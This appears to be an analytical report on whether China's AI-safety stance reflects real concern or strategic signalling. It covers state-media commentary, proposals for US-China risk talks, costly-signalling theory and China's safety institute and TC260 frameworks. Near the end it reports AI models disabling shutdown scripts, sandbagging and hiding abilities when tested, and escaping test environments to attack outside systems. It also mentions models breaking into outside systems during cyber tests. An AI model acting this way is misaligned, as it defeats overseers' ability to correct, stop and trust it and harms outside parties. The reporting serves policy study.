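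| Wang Peng | Beijing Academy of Social Sciences | The companies are fighting over who writes the industry's rules | Global Times |
| Liang Huaixin | University of International Business and Economics | Washington's AI advantage needs protecting, and safety is the pretext | Global Times |

Chinese analysts have some good evidence for their reading. Amodei asked for a slowdown and, in the same essay, for tighter chip controls and stronger action against distillation. He wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. The investigation also pointed to commercial motives. Amodei's essay appeared the day after Reuters disclosed Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and the company had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business over ten years.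 Zhang suggested that a public stand on safety could make slower revenue growth look responsible.

None of this shows that Amodei's warnings are insincere, since someone who feared both runaway AI and a Chinese lead might have written the same essay. Ma also predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that by December Amodei and Altman were saying their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and that Altman said this had been a real competitive setback. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are evidence against Ma's prediction.

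The American government's refusal to slow down is a bigger problem for the containment argument. Qi Xijia's report deals with it by treating both the executives who want a slowdown and the officials who reject one as protectionists trying to contain China. On that reading, nothing Americans say about the pace of AI could count against the argument.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The account also wanted Washington to apply safety rules to American companies first. Catherine Thorbecke, who reported the warning in her column in The Korea Times, traces the fear to American export controls and blacklists of Chinese companies, which Washington has justified on national security grounds. According to Trivium China Podcast, Chinese officials have recently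 made a related complaint that banning distillation would be an unfair trading practice.

Some evidence suggests that this suspicion is more than propaganda. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, recalled that Beijing initially gave the American request for AI safety talks "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials were unhappy about export controls and the growing competition. They agreed later, once they saw that they would give up little by talking. Their reluctance also counts against the slow-rivals reading, because a government that hoped to restrain American developers through safety talks would have welcomed the invitation.

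The Global Times reports are good evidence of what state media want foreigners to hear, but poor evidence of what Chinese experts think in private. They don't identify any of the eight as an AI safety researcher, and none of them defends Amodei's motives. An account such as Yuyuan Tantian is useful to Beijing partly because it can publish a position that no official has to defend.

State media have not always opposed slowing down, either. In February 2026 China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview by a *People's Daily* commentator in which Zeng Yi argued for putting safety first. Its headline ended "Better slow than sorry". China Daily added that the views weren't necessarily its own, and seven months later it attacked a proposal to slow down that came from the American executives and on different terms.

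### A shared danger that governments can manage

In late September, just after Xi and Trump agreed to set up their AI incident channel, Liu Chong made the most detailed Chinese proposal for cooperation. Liu, who has a background in arms control, directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* summarises Liu (2024) as arguing that if Moscow and Washington could agree on a framework during the Cold War, Beijing and Washington should be able to do so now.

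Liu wants the two countries to begin with a common vocabulary for AI risk, according to Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자' 美에 제안*, a Korean news report. He says they would have to agree on how much an AI system can do on its own before its autonomy becomes dangerous, which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training as the risk grows.

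Liu doubts that negotiators can draw fixed red lines, because the technology changes too quickly. He proposes that governments raise or lower their response as the risk changes. But Chinese and Western scientists did list red lines in the Beijing statement of March 2024. A graded system might be easier to agree on and update, but it would be easier to evade, since each government could argue that a worrying result belonged one level lower.

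Under Liu's plan, neither country would have to share model weights or core technology, or copy the other's industrial policy. He wants risk management to continue even if the technological competition gets worse. But the plan isn't neutral, since he says American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed. He also objects to a few leading firms deciding the direction of AI governance.

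His affiliation makes the proposal both more interesting and more suspect. Two weeks earlier the minister in charge of state security had published a list of six AI risks that left out runaway systems, and now an analyst at his ministry's think tank was discussing when to stop training a model. Think tanks can float ideas that ministers haven't adopted, so the proposal isn't necessarily policy. An intelligence ministry would also learn a great deal from hearing how American laboratories define and detect dangerous behaviour. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials likewise recommended the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

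A small version of Liu's vocabulary already exists. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, founded the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. CISS has held 14 rounds of AI dialogue with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. A CISS report of June 2026 says that each side has published three glossaries. The two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Progress has been slow, even though the participants were scholars and retired officials with no AI models of their own to protect.

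The talks with Brookings began three years before ChatGPT, so Fu's centre didn't take up the subject in response to the current American debate. But the talks were about AI and international security, and an early interest in military AI is weak evidence of fear that an AI system could escape human control. The title of Fu's essay, *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, places the duty on the strongest countries. A more recent essay from Tsinghua CISS describes the two countries as starting to converge on the importance of AI safety, and cites the heads of leading laboratories in both.

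Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing on 15 September that the two countries had "a growing need" to cooperate on AI, Associated Press reported. A day earlier, the Foreign Ministry had complained about fearmongering. Cui also advises the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs and joined its unofficial AI dialogue with Americans in February 2025, according to Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue*. Retired diplomats such as Cui and Fu can sound friendlier than a spokesman, and their contacts make them useful channels. But their role in these dialogues is to keep Americans talking, so a warm remark from either is weak evidence of what the leadership fears.

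The strongest warning came from the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, which wrote in mid-November that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Chan had argued in September that extinction was not central to Chinese policy. That may still be true, because the article didn't call for a slowdown and may represent only the journal's view. But it is now much harder to argue that only scientists in China discuss the risk.

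### Chinese arguments against slowing down

Several senior Chinese technologists accept that advanced AI needs limits but see no case for a general slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" but wanted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. He had warned in 2021 that an intelligence explosion could end in catastrophe. Gao directs a major laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, so he has the expertise to judge the danger and an interest in continued development.

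Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, was more sceptical. He described AI as an engineering system built by people, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He argued that evidence and markets should set its pace, not "powerful figures with vested interests". He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation. The comparison would reassure Yao or Zeng only if engineers could test a superhuman model as thoroughly as they test an aircraft. Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

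Chinese writers also criticise their own system, though often for being too slow. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, reported an academic's warning that China would lose power, and perhaps leverage over Taiwan, unless it overhauled its approach to innovation. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, openly urged using subsidies, finance and "diplomatic pressure" to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI. The essay shows that a Chinese scholar can publish work about the pursuit of influence, at least when he approves of it.

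### The same inference on both sides

American critics of China and Chinese critics of America both compare the other side's words with its deeds. Global Times argued that Anthropic would not still be buying computing power if it really believed in slowing down. American critics can make the same argument about China's government, which calls for human control of AI but leaves most tests for catastrophic risk voluntary. Both sides find a selfish motive, which is usually there, and conclude that the stated fear must be false.

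Beijing could also hardly have avoided criticism from some Americans. The Daily Wire attacked Xue and Zeng for discussing the danger with Sanders, while Sacks cited Beijing's refusal to slow down as a reason not to negotiate. Sheehan, quoted by Thorbecke, warns that unless each side can see what the other is doing about safety, leaders will "understandably assume the worst".

Leia Wang, a scholar affiliated with the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the American government thinks AI is risky, but that its first concern about China is technological competition. She said Beijing saw the slowdown proposal as an American effort to assert dominance.

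Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, offers a more general explanation in *超越二元论* (2025). He classifies AI risks by how serious they are and how easily people can identify them. When two countries disagree about how serious a risk is, he argues, they also differ in their precautions and their willingness to cooperate, which causes friction. Loss of control is a likely example, because it would be very serious but is hard to recognise in advance. A government that sees little danger will tend to suspect the motives of one that sees a lot. Liu's shared vocabulary would help by making the risk easier to identify.

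### Where the two cases differ

Chinese critics mostly judge American companies rather than the American state, whereas American critics focus mostly on the Chinese state. An executive who exaggerates a danger to protect his market share has to persuade a government that may dislike him, and in 2026 he failed to do so. If Chinese leaders exaggerated a danger, they could direct the ministries, the state press and, to a large extent, the companies.

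American developers have also published more evidence of their own safety problems. Chen Qingrui's report cites Anthropic's admission that Claude models had broken into outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for cyber risk. No outsider could assemble a similar list for China's leading developers, many of which release models without any safety results.

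Outsiders can test China's open-weight models for themselves, and Liu's complaint about closed American models is fair. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to the platform's figures cited by Global Times. But a model's weights don't show what went wrong during training or what its developers decided to ignore. China could also become less open. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

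The two countries differ most in how much room they leave for independent criticism. Global Times relied on Reuters, *The Wall Street Journal* and Sacks to argue that American executives were insincere, but Chinese critics of Beijing have far less freedom to speak. The China Media Project has described Xi's crackdown on influential online commentators, one of whom, the businessman Charles Xue, confessed on state television. None of the Chinese writers discussed here accuses the government of using AI safety as a cover, but that doesn't show Beijing is sincere, because such an accusation could be dangerous to publish. Their statements that Beijing has little reason to script, such as Liu's question about when to stop training, deserve more attention.

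The contrast holds better for American companies and newspapers than for the American government. Gewirtz recalled that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety until Anthropic briefed them on the Mythos model. In China, the monthly output of published research on frontier safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures that Thorbecke cites.

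At the Hong Kong forum, Gong called for mandatory incident reporting. He wanted Beijing and Washington to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents a country must report. Chinese developers would then have to disclose the kind of failures that Global Times could read about only in American companies' reports.

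## What evidence could separate concern from signaling

An incident-reporting law of the kind Gong proposed would embarrass Chinese developers and might delay their products. A government that only wanted to look responsible would be less likely to pass it than one that feared an accident, so its passage could be some evidence of real concern. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) argues more generally that a credible signal must carry a disadvantage for a dishonest sender, though it may carry none for an honest one.

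The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he separated signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", from indices, which are too demanding to fake or too much part of the actor's make-up. In an April 2025 statement listed by MIRI, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called for China and the United States to build trust and "address the existential risks of AI". This is a good example of a signal, because someone who didn't believe in those risks could have said the same.

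The question bank that Chinese developers must use to test their chatbots is closer to an index. Regulators need it to catch the answers that worry them, so its questions about Taiwan reveal the regulators' priorities, even though nobody wrote the questions for foreigners. But an index becomes less reliable once its producers know that outsiders are watching. Western analysts now read Party study materials closely, and a drafter who knew this could add a sentence aimed at them.

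### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways leaders can make their intentions credible. They can tie their hands by making a commitment so publicly that voters or other domestic audiences would punish them for abandoning it. Or they can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, though he acknowledged that this logic doesn't hold in every real case.

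*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorted costs by when the sender incurs them and whether the amount depends on what the sender does later. It added two mechanisms, installment costs and reducible costs. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

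CSET classes public commitments to test AI models, such as the Chinese company pledges of December 2024, as **tying hands**. Promising to test is riskier for a company that doesn't intend to do it, because it could be caught, but only if somebody is able and willing to punish it. The pledges have no enforcement mechanism. Governments' promises have a similar problem. Yoder says domestic audiences often care more about looking strong than about keeping cooperative promises to a rival. Foreign partners can punish a broken promise only if they are able to walk away, which would be hard for WAICO members that came to rely on China for training and computing power.

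CSET's examples of sunk costs include registration requirements for algorithms and spending on testing facilities. China's registration system takes developers time and money, but so far it has mostly served political and data security. CnAISDA required less spending because its founders assembled it from existing institutes.

Even a large sunk cost can fail to expose an insincere government if that government would gain enough from being believed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive America would gain more from being believed than a restrained one, so it would willingly make the same sacrifices. The same problem arises for China under the slow-rivals reading. If a new $100 million safety institute helped bring about an American pause worth billions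 to Beijing, Beijing would build the institute even if it cared only about the pause.

**Installment costs** are costs the sender commits itself to bearing in the future. Xi's offer of training places to developing countries is an example, but as Quek notes of many such commitments, the sender may later stop honouring it. CSET's examples are more closely related to catastrophic risk: long-term verification of AI systems, and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres. China keeping such tools running under foreign scrutiny would be much better evidence of concern than the training places, which a government seeking influence would also provide.

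**Reducible costs** are those the sender pays at once but can partly recover through its later conduct. CSET suggests investment in AI models whose reasoning people can interpret, and China's 2025 Action Plan calls for such research. A government that then used AI cautiously in hospitals or power grids would recover some of the money through fewer failures. But so would a government that only wanted reliable products, which limits what we can conclude from the spending.

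Quek also tested the four mechanisms in experiments. Tied hands, sunk costs and installment costs made a signal more credible only when the cost was high, while reducible costs did so even when the cost was low. Most of China's safety measures have cost the government little, so it is not surprising that many foreigners discount them.

### Reassuring a distrustful rival

A state that wants to reassure a rival can also accept a risk. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that costly signals can work between trustworthy states if those states will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones will. Kydd (2005) later argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* that trustworthy states can then cooperate even if they strongly distrust each other.

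If Beijing let American experts test a Chinese model for dangerous abilities before its release, the visitors might learn commercial secrets or publicise an embarrassing flaw, and Washington might refuse to open American laboratories in return. Leaders who feared losing control of AI could find those risks worth taking, because checks on both countries' models would reduce that danger, whereas leaders who wanted prestige could get it more safely by hosting another summit.

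The US–China incident channel involves much less risk. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd, 2000) uses a mathematical model to show how small cooperative gestures can build trust, so the channel may be a sensible place to begin. But its existence is weak evidence of concern, because a government that didn't fear AI could also join at little risk.

Scholars disagree about how often reassurance can work. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the debate, some believe that well-meaning states can always find a gesture that gives up enough to convince a rival without being too dangerous to make. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about one another, expect competition even between states that mean no harm.

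Yoder's 2026 article explains why China's intentions in particular are hard to judge. A rising country has an incentive to cooperate while others can still hold it back, whatever it plans to do later. In the early 2000s, cooperating with American-led institutions helped China avoid containment, so American observers could learn little about its intentions from that cooperation. In AI, American chip controls give China a reason to sound cooperative whether it is motivated by concern about safety or by ambition.

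The other reason is that a country may share a goal and let a stronger country pay for it. The United States did this in the late nineteenth century, when it kept its tariffs high while Britain supported an open world economy. A Chinese government that feared runaway AI might leave much of the expensive safety research to American laboratories and read what they published. Low Chinese spending on such research is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it first appears.

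### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising beliefs using evidence. The formula multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by its likelihood, the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives revised probabilities that add up to 100%.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of China's motives. The example treats the four readings as competing accounts of Beijing's dominant motive and gives each a starting probability of 25%. It then compares a voluntary risk framework with a law that makes tests for catastrophic risk binding, taking each piece of evidence alone.

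| Reading | Start | Framework: likelihood | Framework: product | Framework: revised | Binding tests: likelihood | Binding tests: product | Binding tests: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | 25% | 0.80 | 0.2000 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.1000 | 62% |
| Influence | 25% | 0.70 | 0.1750 | 27% | 0.10 | 0.0250 | 15% |
| Slow-rivals | 25% | 0.50 | 0.1250 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 8% |
| Political-control | 25% | 0.60 | 0.1500 | 23% | 0.10 | 0.0250 | 15% |
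| Total | 100% | | 0.6500 | 100% | | 0.1625 | 100% |

The framework raises the probability of the concern reading from 25% to about 31% (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and 0.2 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.31). The binding tests raise it from the same 25% to about 62% (0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, and 0.1 ÷ 0.1625 ≈ 0.62).

The framework barely changes the probabilities of the competing readings, because a concerned government would very likely publish one and so would a government with other motives. It is only slightly more likely under the concern reading than under the influence reading, by a ratio of 8 to 7. Binding tests would be much stronger evidence of concern because they are four times as likely under the concern reading as under the influence reading. This is true even though they are less likely to appear. Under the concern reading they are half as likely as a framework, since even a worried government might lack the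 expertise to write them or hesitate to delay its companies.

Weak evidence can add up if each piece is independent. Ten independent documents with the framework's likelihoods would favour concern over influence by almost four to one, about as much as one binding law. But Chinese policy texts are rarely independent because they often repeat one another, as Xi's call for human control did.

The same method applies to missing evidence. The chance of seeing no binding tests is 0.6 under the concern reading, 0.9 under the influence and political-control readings, and 0.95 under the slow-rivals reading. On these numbers, the lack of a Chinese law requiring tests for help with biological or chemical weapons lowers the probability of the concern reading from 25% to 18%, which is far from refuting it.

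These results depend on the likelihoods, which are guesses, and two analysts who agree on every fact about China could still choose different ones. For example, an analyst who thinks the Party would welcome binding tests as another way to supervise companies might raise the political-control likelihood from 0.1 to 0.3. After a binding law, the probability of concern would then be 47% and that of political control 35%.

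### Seven observable tests

The table sets out the conduct one would expect if a single motive dominated.

| Test | Concern | Influence | Slow-rivals | Political-control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Mandatory tests for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control | Voluntary frameworks that other countries can adopt | Strict limits proposed for American developers, loose ones at home | Mandatory rules on content, users and data |
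| Budgets | Lasting funds for safety research, publicised or not | Money for summits, training and international offices | Little for safety, much for chips and faster development | Money for censorship and monitoring |
| Enforcement against a national champion | Regulators hold back a leading model because of a dangerous ability | Rare action, with publicity abroad | No action that would slow a leading company | Penalties for political content or data leaks |
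| Domestic wording | Officials and companies receive instructions about catastrophic risk | Texts stress China's standing and markets abroad | Calm at home, alarm in messages to Americans | Subversion, rumours and social order come first |
| Incident disclosure | Prompt reports of dangerous failures, including Chinese ones | Selective reports that make China look responsible | Publicity for American failures, silence about Chinese ones | Reports to the authorities, little to the public |
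| Acceptance of verification | Mutual checks, even at some risk to secrets | Talks and light reviews without intrusive inspection | Demands for inspections in America, resistance in China | Close state inspection at home, little foreign access |
| Restraint at a cost | China delays a dangerous model and accepts the commercial loss | Restraint only when it brings recognition | Calls for a pause while Chinese development continues | Limits on public products, continued development for the state |

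The details of a decision matter more than a pass-or-fail verdict on China. If regulators held back an Alibaba model because testers had used it to design a pathogen, neither a desire for prestige nor censorship would explain the decision well. If they cited only "safety", we would need to know what the model had done.

Spending on AI safety is informative only when compared with spending on AI development. According to Lawfare, Chinese cities have been competing to reward AI developers, and Beijing has a 2026 programme of vouchers for computing power. These subsidies suggest that local governments want faster development. They would be easier to reconcile with fear of catastrophe if companies had to pass safety tests to receive them.

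Limits on open-weight models would be ambiguous too. If regulators restricted only foreigners' access to the weights, the most likely motive would be to protect Chinese technology. If they also kept the weights from most Chinese users, fear of misuse would be a better explanation, though they could also be worried about dissidents using the models.

Domestic wording requires less sacrifice than the other kinds of conduct in the table, but instructions that officials must carry out are better evidence than speeches. Restraint that requires sacrifice would be the strongest evidence and perhaps the hardest to observe, because outsiders may never hear about a model that a laboratory decided not to train.

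### Why the tests can mislead

A Chinese laboratory might stop a dangerous experiment and tell only a ministry, and foreign analysts would wrongly conclude that it had shown no restraint. CSET acknowledges that signals need openness, which can conflict with privacy and security. Patell and Guest explain that verification would require inspectors to establish both that known AI systems are safe and that no secret ones exist. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track much of a country's computing power. They would also need to know that nobody had altered a model after they checked it.

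A government's motives may also differ from those of the companies and cities under it, so a city's computing vouchers are little evidence of how the Politburo views the risk of human extinction. Observers often overlook this difference. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. Americans can make the same mistake by treating DeepSeek's abilities as an extension of Chinese state power.

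Mixed motives are a problem for the Bayes example, which assumes that one motive dominates. A result of 50% for concern and 50% for political control would mean that we can't tell which dominates, not that Beijing cares equally about both. Yoder compares inferring motives to solving an equation with two unknowns, because an outsider knows neither what a state wants on an issue nor how much it cares about that issue relative to others. China's claims in the South China Sea, for instance, could be about natural resources, military power, control of trade or national identity. Similarly, a Chinese rule that developers must be able to shut down any model immediately could come from fear of a runaway system or from a wish to silence chatbots quickly. A government trying to reassure a rival would name whichever motive the rival found less threatening.

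Motives also change. A new leader may have different aims, and a country that becomes much stronger may stop behaving as it did when it was weak. Patell and Guest treat these as separate problems, and both apply to China, which might one day lead in AI. Yoder sees a similar change in foreign policy, where China once played down its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea and now openly stresses its willingness to fight over them. Change could also favour the concern reading, for example if a serious accident frightened leaders who had thought the danger remote.

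American pressure can make Chinese motives harder to see. Good Authority, a political science website, argued during Trump's first term that when Washington uses strong measures to secure China's short-term cooperation, it cannot discern China's long-term intentions. If the United States offered advanced chips in return for safety tests, it would struggle to distinguish the tests Beijing wanted anyway from those it ran only to get the chips.

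The people judging China have their own biases and interests. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, argues that these influence which evidence observers find credible, and she expects a country's political leaders and its intelligence services to judge the same adversary differently. Analysts can guard against this by writing down, before the evidence arrives, how likely it would be under each reading. An analyst who says in advance that binding tests would be strong evidence of concern can't easily dismiss them later as public relations.

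Another precaution is to apply the same tests to other countries. In late 2026 American developers would do fairly well on incident disclosure, while Trump's rejection of global regulation would count against Washington on accepting verification. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. CSET warns that American statements about democratic values in AI can invite charges of hypocrisy. If Washington failed one of these tests, most American analysts would consider commercial pressure or disagreement within the government before concluding that nobody there feared AI, and they should do the same when Beijing fails.

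## What the Chinese state has built and made binding

The Chinese state's commitment to AI safety is easiest to test by its budgets and binding rules, because institutes and laws leave a public record. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, had no staff or budget of its own when researchers examined it in 2025. The third TC260 framework describes loss of control in detail but is not binding. Chinese law does impose requirements on developers, mainly about the output of their public products, and in 2026 regulators began writing rules for AI agents that act on their own.

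### How CnAISDA came about

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s, and the new institutes gave them a model to copy. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a national institute.

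The Party leadership called for an AI safety oversight system the next month. According to AI Frontiers, many observers expected this to produce an institute to test advanced models. The official explanation of the decision was less promising, since the risks it mentioned were to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations".

Several groups then seem to have competed for the national role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and new websites claimed to represent China's version. In September 2024, Zeng Yi, who came to lead the Beijing institute, showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months passed without an official announcement.

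In November 2024 the US Commerce Department convened an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. Its ten founding members did not include China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from Stanford University, reports three explanations for China's absence that observers discussed in private. Chinese ministries may have been unable to agree, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Beijing may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute that was then not invited. DigiChina thought the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason China could not formally join.

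CnAISDA debuted three months later at a side event of the Paris AI summit. The timing supports the influence reading, because Beijing backed an institute soon after missing a meeting that required one. But Chinese scientists had wanted an institute before the San Francisco meeting, so exclusion can explain the government's support better than the scientists'.

The main figures behind CnAISDA were Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister. Fu presented it in Paris and in a newspaper article as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes, although its website did not list her. DigiChina names eight member institutions:

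- Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number CnAISDA uses
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the launch
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- the China Center for Information Industry Development

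The last of these is a surprising choice. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates bodies such as the semiconductor industry association, and has done little work on AI policy abroad. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration or may have been included to argue for development alongside the many advocates of safety.

CnAISDA's Chinese name puts development before safety and uses "network" where the English name has "association". Singer and colleagues think the order may reflect a wish to stress safety abroad and development at home. DigiChina considers it unsurprising that both "safety" and "development" appear, since balancing the two is one of Xi's main themes. The website is better evidence of the intended audience, because it existed only in English, and an institute that meant to help Chinese developers test their models would have needed one in Chinese.

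Both the Chinese and English versions of CnAISDA's launch document refer to AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. The English version calls for early warning "thresholds" for such systems, while the Chinese calls more vaguely for early warning. Because CnAISDA shared the text at an event in Paris, even the Chinese version is weak evidence of what officials in China were being told.

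### What the institute can do

CnAISDA advises the Chinese government and represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that it had no separate staff, research teams or budget, and that autumn they reported in AI Frontiers that it still had no dedicated staff or budget. Britain gave its safety institute £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, who test models for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks.

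Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support". An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has publicly confirmed this, but neither said who supervises it. CnAISDA's lack of a budget fits Singer and colleagues' view that Beijing mainly wanted a part in global discussions. Beijing gained a representative abroad by backing a coalition of existing bodies, without paying for a new laboratory or requiring any company to submit a model.

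CnAISDA looks somewhat better when compared with other countries' institutes. Canada, France and India also built theirs from existing organisations, so the structure alone is not a sign of bad faith. CnAISDA made catastrophic risk a central subject, while France and India did not mention the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when they announced their institutes. Some of CnAISDA's members also test models for political content and, in some cases, for help with dangerous chemicals, although Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. So while the missing budget shows that the government had not paid for new capacity under CnAISDA's name, it does not show that China spends nothing on testing.

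American policy has also limited what CnAISDA can do. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, which discourages Americans from working with it even where the law allows contact.

CnAISDA was more visible by July 2025, when it held well-attended panels at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and a smaller group of companies renewed their safety pledges under its name. AI Frontiers argued that a larger role for CnAISDA inside China would be stronger evidence that the leadership took frontier risks seriously. Signs from September 2026 suggest that other bodies had that role and that CnAISDA had not become the centre of China's safety system. The internet regulator's own research institute and technical centre helped to draft the third TC260 framework. A researcher at that institute told CCTV that testing should combine companies'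 own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, and he did not mention CnAISDA. The framework's principle on international cooperation lists WAICO as a platform to use. These signs do not show whether CnAISDA has since hired staff.

### Three editions of the TC260 framework

The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) in Guangzhou on 9 September 2024, as Xinhua reported in *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). TC260 presents the framework as a way to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The framework was non-binding guidance, according to a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*.

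The second edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 15 September 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the new edition refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The committee also added a governing principle on preventing loss of control. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, in a commentary on the internet regulator's website, called this a "major leap" and listed humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework was meant to protect.

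The committee released the third edition on 14 September 2026, and Xinhua carried the announcement that evening. According to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the release came at the opening of China's cybersecurity week in Jinan.

| Edition | Released | Catastrophic risks | Guidance for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Included help with biological and chemical weapons, and AI that copies itself | General safety guidelines for developers, service providers and users |
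| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Gave more attention to loss of control and the abuse of open-source models | Measures graded by risk, covering an AI system's whole life |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Added recursive self-improvement, deception of evaluators, refusal to shut down and escape from tests | Safety checks during training, and detailed controls on AI agents |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with a warning that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement. It says people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control. The flaws it lists in AI models include taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators and hiding real abilities.

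They support this list with cases from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to stop. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. In the most serious cases, models broke out of their test environments and attacked real outside systems to improve their scores. The drafters name no company, but the description resembles the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier. They also warn that an agent pursuing a legitimate task could launch a cyberattack without being told to.

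Chen Yixin's list of six risks, published the day before, has nothing comparable. The framework is strong evidence that Chinese officials understand loss of control as a technical problem, because a drafter who only wanted to sound responsible could have repeated Xi's phrase about human control. It is weaker evidence that they fear it. The governing principles promise timely action against risks to human survival, and call for monitoring, warning and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. But they also make innovation and development the "first priority", and such promises are easy to make in a non-binding document.

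Other parts of the text have little to do with runaway AI. It lists foreign export controls as an inherent risk of AI, alongside faults in chips and software. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, according to OhmyNews. Such clauses would help China's diplomats, and the committee included a full English version in the document. But the drafters also acknowledge the safety weaknesses of open models, which China promotes abroad.

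The advice on agents is the most practical part. As OhmyNews describes it, a company should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require a person to approve high-risk actions, and cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it. The article compares this to managing an employee from hiring to departure.

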